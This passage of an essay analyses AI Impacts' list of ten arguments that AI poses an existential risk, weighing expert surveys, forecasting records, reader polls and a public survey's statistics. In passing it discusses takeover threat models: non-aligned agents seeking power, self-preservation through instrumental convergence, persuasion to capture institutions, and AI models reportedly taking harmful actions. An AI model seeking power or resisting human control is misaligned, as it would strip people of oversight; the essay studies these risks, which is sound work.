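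That was too optimistic, at least for AI itself. In July 2026 the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* still thought the world lacked the technical and governance tools to slow AI development deliberately. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but they can't show what its computers are doing. Verification also helps only governments that want an agreement. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a more moderate pace. It also reports that the Trump administration rejected a slowdown; the president said, "Whoever wins AI, wins." An expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought an agreement could be even harder to negotiate than Cold War nuclear treaties.

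The same commenter expected little competition in AI, because a few similar companies in one American state have most of the influence. The employees who signed the statement disagree, and describe "intense competitive pressure" on every company and country not to slow down alone. AI Impacts suggests that rivals race partly because they don't know who will win, so better information about who is ahead could reduce racing. But the president gave America's lead over China as a reason to keep going.

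The premise about competition is therefore well supported for AI development. The missing premise about catastrophe has much less support, and it probably has to come from the arguments about non-aligned agents or dangerous tools. Competition may explain why people would fail to stop a deadly disaster they could see coming, without itself causing the disaster.

### Large impacts

AI will have very large effects on the world, and large effects tend to bring large risks. Many experts think the first premise is probably true. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the median expert on one forecasting panel expects AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040.

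But whether AI's impact counts as "large" depends on how much one counts as a single development. "AI" covers many technologies, and almost any group that broad looks important. AI Impacts asks whether "modern science" or another year of global agriculture's survival is one development, and why one should consider AI as a whole rather than one improvement to an algorithm. The right comparison is also unclear. A world that never develops AI and a world that stays as it is now are both very unlikely, so how much the real future differs from either may not matter much.

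Grace and Young also point out that continuing to produce electricity has an enormous effect compared with stopping, yet nobody considers power companies an existential risk. A defender of the argument could reply that new developments are the danger, because people have had time to adapt to old ones. This is reasonable, but electricity was once new, and it transformed the world without coming close to ending humanity.

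The wiki's more modest conclusion in 2021 was that AI is worth trying to influence. Even for that conclusion, AI Impacts finds the rule more useful for ruling out trivial matters than for ranking important ones. Someone could use it to decide against spending half an hour choosing jam, but not to decide whether to work on AI or on better institutions. As an argument for existential risk, it gives a reason to look for dangers, but identifying any requires other arguments.

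### Expert opinion

The last argument is that the people best placed to judge often estimate a 0.4% to 5% chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment. A reader of AI Impacts' blog objected that 5% makes a catastrophe possible but not likely. This doesn't defeat the argument, because a 5% chance of such a catastrophe is still a risk.

The 5% comes from AI Impacts' own 2023 survey of AI researchers, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The 0.4% matches a 2022 forecasting tournament in which 88 superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, gave a median probability of 0.38% that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. The median among the tournament's 29 AI experts was 3%. The tournament's question is narrower than the survey's, which includes permanent disempowerment and in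 most versions has no deadline, so the lower end of the range doesn't measure existential risk as the list defines it.

Newer estimates are even further apart, and they depend heavily on which experts are asked. In 2025, a group of superforecasters gave a median of 0.15% by 2100, though the organisers asked for an intuitive impression rather than a detailed forecast. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential security gave a median of 25%, but most of them presumably went because they were already worried.

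Prominent researchers have also become more outspoken. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) covers a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced development. The survey result is weaker evidence about the probability of catastrophe, since someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely can still want to slow down.

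#### How far to trust the numbers

In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, critics said the 2023 survey's questions encouraged alarm. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part. He objected that some questions told respondents to assume that AI would eventually outperform humans at everything, and he doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risks carefully. Tim van Erven, who took part and regretted it, complained that the questions never specified how AI would cause extinction.

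In AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the survey, Grace replies that the invitation did not mention risk and that about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so the result probably doesn't come from worried researchers being more likely to take part. The median was also 5% among people who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. This answers the charge of bias well, but it strengthens Dietterich's other complaint. If people who have thought little about the subject give the same median as everyone else, the number may not reflect much thought.

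Wording can change experts' answers dramatically. When AI Impacts asked about machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and then about the full automation of human jobs, the median dates differed by more than 69 years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. The medians for the extinction questions varied less, at 5% or 10%, but they were inconsistent. The question about any AI advances got 5%, while the question about one cause, human inability to control AI, got 10%, even though the risk from one cause can't exceed the risk from all of them.

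In another experiment, people who first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X" gave extinction probabilities almost a million times lower. Grace points out that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that someone who meant a tiny probability would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%. She still treats the survey's forecasts as rough estimates.

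Grace and Young's own counterargument is that none of these groups has shown skill at forecasting speculative events more than five years ahead. Recent experience supports this. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. In December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics around 2054, but AI seems to have solved one, a Millennium Prize problem, in September 2026.

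Forecasters do better over short periods. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for a very hard mathematics test was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The largest error was underestimating the score on a test of hacking skills by 20 percentage points. On a question closer to that of catastrophe, Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

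The forecasting record shows that experts can badly misjudge what AI will be able to do, but not that they underestimate how much harm it will cause. Faster progress than they expected leaves less time to prepare, which is some reason to raise their risk estimates. There is also reason to give the superforecasters' 0.4% estimate less weight, since they underestimated progress the most.

#### Whether expert opinion is separate evidence

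If the other nine arguments persuaded the experts, the experts' opinion adds little for someone who has already weighed those arguments. A LessWrong commenter argued that expert belief is not what makes AI dangerous, and that "experts think this" is not what convinced the experts.

On the other hand, many experts barely know the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning. About 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as self-preservation. The least concerned were the least familiar with such concepts. Familiarity may make people worried, but people who are already worried may also read more about safety. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from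 a single fellowship programme.

Ignorance doesn't explain all of the disagreement either. In 2023, 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI spent eight weeks reading and debating. By the end each side could summarise the other's arguments well, but they still disagreed.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. The models learned from human writing, including writing about this risk, so their agreement is an extreme case of borrowed opinion and adds little to what people had already said.

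Experts' opinions are better informed but less independent as evidence when they know the arguments well. Their views are most useful to someone who has not studied the arguments and wonders whether any serious researcher is worried. Grace gives a similar reason for running the survey: people often assumed that nobody working in AI feared an existential catastrophe, and the answers show that many do.

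## How the arguments were rated, and objections to the division

Grace and Young asked their readers, and then the American public, which arguments they found compelling. The answers are hard to interpret, partly because people can mean several things by "compelling".

### Reader polls

Each argument on the AI Impacts blog had a poll with four possible answers. A comment on Grace and Young's LessWrong post contained a poll with the same structure and the question "do you find this argument compelling?" for each argument. Readers voted with reactions, small icons that the site lets people attach to comments. Grace and Young sent EA Forum readers to the LessWrong poll. No tallies are available for either vote, but the LessWrong discussion shows that the argument from expert opinion was in last place when people began arguing about why.

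One commenter was surprised, because the argument from expert opinion seemed obviously good. Others replied that AI experts had a poor record and that, five years earlier, one could have cited something close to an expert consensus against the risk. Another said that expert opinion would not help a safety researcher decide what mathematics to work on. Many LessWrong readers already know the subject, so the argument has little to offer them. One commenter wanted to know how the public and policymakers would rate the arguments, and another asked why anyone would test them on LessWrong rather than on their intended audience.

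Commenters also disagreed about what to ask voters. An argument can be compelling even if the risk it describes is small. One commenter thought all ten gave cause for concern but on very different scales, and so wanted voters to give numbers. Another replied that the numbers would at least have to be odds, because the same argument changes people's probabilities by different amounts depending on where they start. An argument that doubles the odds takes someone from 50% to about 67%, but someone at 99% only to about 99.5%.

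Another proposal was to ask readers what probability they would give if they had seen only one of the arguments. This avoids multiplying odds across overlapping arguments, but readers would have to imagine not knowing nine arguments they had just read. Their answers would also depend heavily on what they believed beforehand, since someone who already expects disaster will give a high number whichever argument they read. It would be better to show each person a single argument and ask for a probability before and after.

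### The public survey

Grace and Young had members of the American public rate the arguments in a survey published in September 2024. They began it as a casual check on whether other people would also be unconvinced by the arguments they found least compelling. The results confused them, so they ran it four times. According to AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, about 570 people took part, 500 of them in the main round.

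Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI would be to make humanity "go extinct or be substantially disempowered". They then read one of the ten arguments or a control argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again. The control argument was introduced with the same text as the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

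#### The effect of counterarguments

In the first round, participants also saw counterarguments. Of the 40 people Grace and Young counted, 21 lowered their p(doom), 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged. Some who lowered it still called the argument fairly compelling. In the main round, which had no counterarguments, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average rise, excluding the control argument, was about 1.3%.

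Chance is a less plausible explanation for the fall than for the rise. If each of the 28 people who changed their minds in the smaller group had been equally likely to move either way, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 7 would happen about 1.3% of the time. In the main round, about 100 people moved up and 75 moved down. That gap of 5 percentage points has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 2.6 points, so it is only weak evidence that the arguments raised anyone's estimate. The two groups also took part in different rounds, so something other than the counterarguments may explain part of the difference between them.

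A commenter on the survey found it embarrassing for humans that counterarguments could reverse the effect so dramatically. But becoming less worried after hearing good objections is not irrational, especially for someone who had never thought about the question and began with a guess. The commenter suggested following each counterargument with a response. This might reverse the effect again, but it might also cancel the effect of merely seeing that a counterargument exists.

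The published list follows each argument with objections but no replies to them. This format seems to have lowered people's estimates, so some readers may have finished the list less worried than they began. The reader polls and the main round of the survey also tested different things, because only the people voting in the polls saw the objections.

#### Buttons, sliders and starting estimates

Before reading anything, participants gave a mean p(doom) of 24% and a median of 11%. Their answers depended on whether they typed a number, moved a slider or chose a button with a range on it. People with buttons gave substantially lower estimates. Young thinks the buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable, and Grace agrees. Experts' answers also changed with the format when AI Impacts surveyed them, so it would be a mistake to quote 24% or 11% as what Americans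 believe.

People who answered using sliders changed their answers most often, in both directions. Grace's explanation is that it is hard to choose the same number twice without remembering it. If so, some of the people whose answers changed had not changed their minds.

The buttons cause a different problem for the average. Grace and Young replaced each range with roughly its geometric mean (the square root of the product of its two ends), so the 1–5% button becomes about 2.2% and the 5–25% button about 11.2%. An estimate that moved from just below 5% to just above it would therefore count as a rise of about nine percentage points.

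#### Which arguments moved people

Grace and Young describe the arguments' effects on p(doom) roughly as follows, from the largest increase to the smallest:

- human non-alignment, catastrophic tools and loss of control via speed;
- second species, competent non-aligned agents and loss of control via inferiority;
- powerful black boxes, large impacts, multi-agent dynamics and the control argument;
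- expert opinion.

They interpret the top group as being about normal human processes getting out of hand, and the next group as being about bad new agents. It would be useful to know that the public worries more about people than about machines, but 500 participants spread over eleven arguments leaves only about 45 for each. If 20% of an argument's readers move up and 15% move down, the standard error of the gap between those shares is:

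√[(0.20 + 0.15 − 0.05²) ÷ 45] ≈ 0.088

That is almost 9 percentage points, or about four people. Even if all eleven arguments had the same effect, the gaps for the best and worst would typically differ by about 28 points through chance, so most of the ranking is unreliable. A survey would need about 545 readers for each argument, or about 6,000 people in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points between two arguments.

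Combining three arguments helps a little, since together they have about 136 readers, which lowers the standard error to 5 points. But Grace and Young seem to have chosen the groups after the results came in. The wiki's overview had put the argument from speed with the three "bad new agents" arguments, and moving it there would make the pattern less clear. Grace and Young's other finding, that the arguments they considered worst also did roughly the worst with readers, is somewhat more trustworthy because it answers the question they started with.

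#### Why expert opinion came last

The expert opinion argument included 5% as an example of experts' estimates. The median starting estimate was 11%, so at least half of the participants began above 5% and had a good reason to lower their estimates if they trusted the experts. Someone who starts at 20% and averages that with the experts' 5% ends at 12.5%, whereas someone who starts at 1% ends at 3%.

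So the argument may have come last because people listened to it. A commenter on AI Impacts' post gave a similar explanation, adding that people probably give higher numbers than they believe. The commenter thought the world would look quite different if the typical person really expected a one-in-nine chance of extinction. Researchers could test the explanation by giving some participants a higher expert estimate, such as the 25% median from the summit on existential security, and seeing whether their answers rise.

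#### What the control argument revealed

The argument about music production ranked third for compellingness and third from last for raising p(doom). All eleven arguments had mean ratings between 2 and 3. Grace and Young called this "a bit of a blow" to the idea that people can tell an argument from random noise.

The participants may not have made a mistake, though. Someone asked to rate the music argument might reasonably have judged how well it showed that AI will contribute to music, and it may have shown that quite well. *How persuaded are you?*, a mathematics education paper that draws on ratings by undergraduates and research mathematicians, finds at least five ways to interpret a question about how persuasive an argument is. If people can interpret the question differently for mathematical arguments, they can surely do so for arguments about existential risk.

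The change in p(doom) looks like the better measure, but the control argument's low position on it is only weak evidence that it works. If none of the real arguments worked any better than the control, which was about music, the control would still have about a 27% chance (3 in 11) of finishing in the bottom three. Some individual answers were also baffling. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5, cut their p(doom) from 26% to 0%, and explained that most people expect AI to be good for future technology.

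### Objections to the list as a whole

The reader who objected that 5% makes a catastrophe possible but not likely had the same complaint about the entire list. In a comment on AI Impacts' blog, this reader said they had often voted no in the polls because they thought they were being asked whether a catastrophe was likely, while someone with the same beliefs who thought the question was whether one was possible could have voted yes every time. The distinction also affects how people should respond, since they might work hard to reduce an unlikely threat but would accept drastic measures only against a near certainty. Grace and Young could have given each conclusion a probability, but they would then have been rating the arguments themselves, which they had left to their readers.

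Another reader thought at least half of the arguments were extremely poorly defined, and said that a classification is valid only if people can use it. This reader expected the list to explain how the risks' remedies differ. Sorting by remedy would change the list considerably. Better ways of giving AI systems acceptable goals would help against both non-aligned agents and a second species, so those two arguments would probably merge. Catastrophic tools would need defences such as faster vaccine production, which would be useful even if every AI system did exactly what its users wanted. Human non-alignment would need limits on whoever controls the best systems. Some remedies might conflict, because making an AI workforce perfectly obedient would make it safer in one respect but also ideal for a coup. The arguments from large impacts and expert opinion don't suggest any particular remedy.

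This is a serious limitation for anyone deciding what to work on. It matters less to someone who only wants to know whether the danger is real, because two arguments with the same remedy can still give different reasons to believe the remedy is needed.

#### Weak counterarguments and weak arguments

A LessWrong commenter called the selected counterarguments "consistently bad" and suspected that Grace and Young had not been talking to good critics. The commenter's example was the claim that technologies capable of causing extinction may not be feasible soon. The commenter replied that AI can already predict protein structures, so it is very easy to dismiss the idea that it won't have applications in biological weapons. But killing everyone with a biological weapon is much harder than making one, so the counterargument could be right even if AI helps someone make such a weapon.

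A better example is one of the replies to the large impacts argument. According to this reply, minor changes often have large effects, as in the butterfly effect, so by the same reasoning perhaps nobody should ever leave the house. Nobody can predict whether the distant effects of leaving the house will be good or bad, and staying at home has distant effects too. People who worry about AI, by contrast, think they have some idea whether its effects will be good or bad.

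Some of the arguments are also weak. Grace and Young themselves counted black boxes, large impacts and multi-agent dynamics among the worst, and Young had struggled to find proponents for these three and two others. A commenter on *Against AI as an existential risk*, a post that compiles arguments for the opposite conclusion, said that collecting everything on one side of a controversy is bound to bring in lower-quality material, and gave the example of a 5,000-word essay with a section titled "Long-winded arguments tend to fail". Grace and Young's list is less one-sided because it includes objections, but it has the same problem. A reader who finds three poor arguments among ten may trust the other seven less, although their quality hasn't changed.

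#### Missing arguments

One LessWrong commenter was worried about AI but thought none of the ten arguments explained why very well, and voted for "you're not done finding arguments". Candidates raised in the discussion that followed were instrumental convergence and the possibility that AI might improve itself and pass some threshold. Another was that AI could become persuasive enough to take over institutions, given that some people already believe things because a chatbot told them so and some powerful people are keen to give AI more power.

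These omitted ideas would mostly strengthen arguments already on the list. Instrumental convergence helps explain why a system with slightly wrong goals would try to gain power, which is the weakest step in the argument from competent non-aligned agents. Including super-persuasion would restore the wiki's premise about manipulation to the argument from inferiority. Self-improvement would make the argument from speed more plausible. Without these ideas, someone could reject an argument on the list for lacking a step that its defenders have long supplied.

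### An AI researcher's ten replies

The most thorough response came from an AI researcher and self-described "mild-AI-worrier", who answered the list premise by premise in *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)*. The researcher thinks the risk is "absolutely real" but disagrees about when it will arrive, and concludes that people should for now continue to make progress on both capabilities and safety.

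The researcher completely accepts the argument from competent non-aligned agents in principle, but adds that AI systems need only be "as aligned as they are powerful". A chatbot that can't take actions is not an existential risk, however violent its goals are. This principle is sensible, but it also means that more capable systems need better goals to be equally safe. It was more reassuring in 2024, before AI models had taken the harmful actions that Anthropic described in 2026.

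The researcher regards several of the other arguments as repetitions. Loss of control via inferiority, in the researcher's view, is the argument about a second species with "a different coat of paint". In catastrophic tools, multi-agent dynamics and large impacts, AI multiplies something bad that people might do into an existential risk. The researcher sees these three as arguments against technological progress in general, because if humanity can't handle a new kind of nuclear weapon that AI helped to invent, it probably couldn't handle one that people invented unaided.

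These three arguments do have a similar form, and noticing this helps avoid counting them as three separate reasons. But a multiplier can matter a great deal. Suppose each group with access to some weapon independently has a 0.1% chance of using it in a given year. The chance that at least one group uses it that year is about 1% with 10 groups and about 9.5% with 100. So whether humanity can handle a given weapon depends partly on how many groups AI helps to get it.

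The researcher also doubts that humans can lose control of the future, because nobody controls it now and humanity is more of a "weird mess of conflicting incentives". A commenter agreed, but thought those incentives would favour AI, much as in gradual disempowerment. For example, shareholders will trust an AI adviser more each time a chief executive overrules it and turns out to be wrong. So people could lose the influence they have over parts of society even if nobody controls the whole.

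The researcher fully agrees with only one argument, human non-alignment, and suggests that spreading AI widely might help, just as the world is probably safer with several nuclear powers than with one. The researcher therefore tended to favour open-source AI in 2024, though this policy would also give more people access to dangerous tools.

#### How far away is the "foreseeable future"?

The researcher's main reply to the core argument is that AI capable of controlling the future is unlikely in the "foreseeable future, with the current paradigms". A commenter asked whether that meant 3, 10, 30, 100 or 1,000 years. The commenter also pointed out that the list is about AI in general, not today's language models. Few people had heard of language models in 2018, and deep learning was obscure in 2004, so the field could change just as much over the next 6 or 20 years.

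Another commenter compared the researcher's position to saying on 5 March 2020 that it was fine to go out for drinks, which stopped being true about ten days later. The reply was that someone could have made the same argument at any earlier point on the curve, and that pausing computer science in the 1950s would have been a mistake. That is right, but it shows only that rapid growth alone doesn't justify stopping. Whether to act now depends on how soon the danger is likely to arrive and how long people need to prepare, and the researcher estimates neither. Nobody can check the prediction without a date, and the surprisingly fast progress since 2024 is a reason to be less confident in it.

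The researcher nevertheless liked Grace and Young's list, calling it a coherent summary that could be answered point by point. Earlier discussions had usually started from "step zero", with someone explaining why AI could be a risk at all, and the researcher found this boring and unproductive. The researcher deliberately responded only to the short summaries, not to the longer work behind them. Other readers also praised the format. One on LessWrong wanted much more discussion of each argument's strengths and weaknesses. Another, on AI Impacts' blog, thought the list separated some subtle effects well but doubted that any of them was existential.
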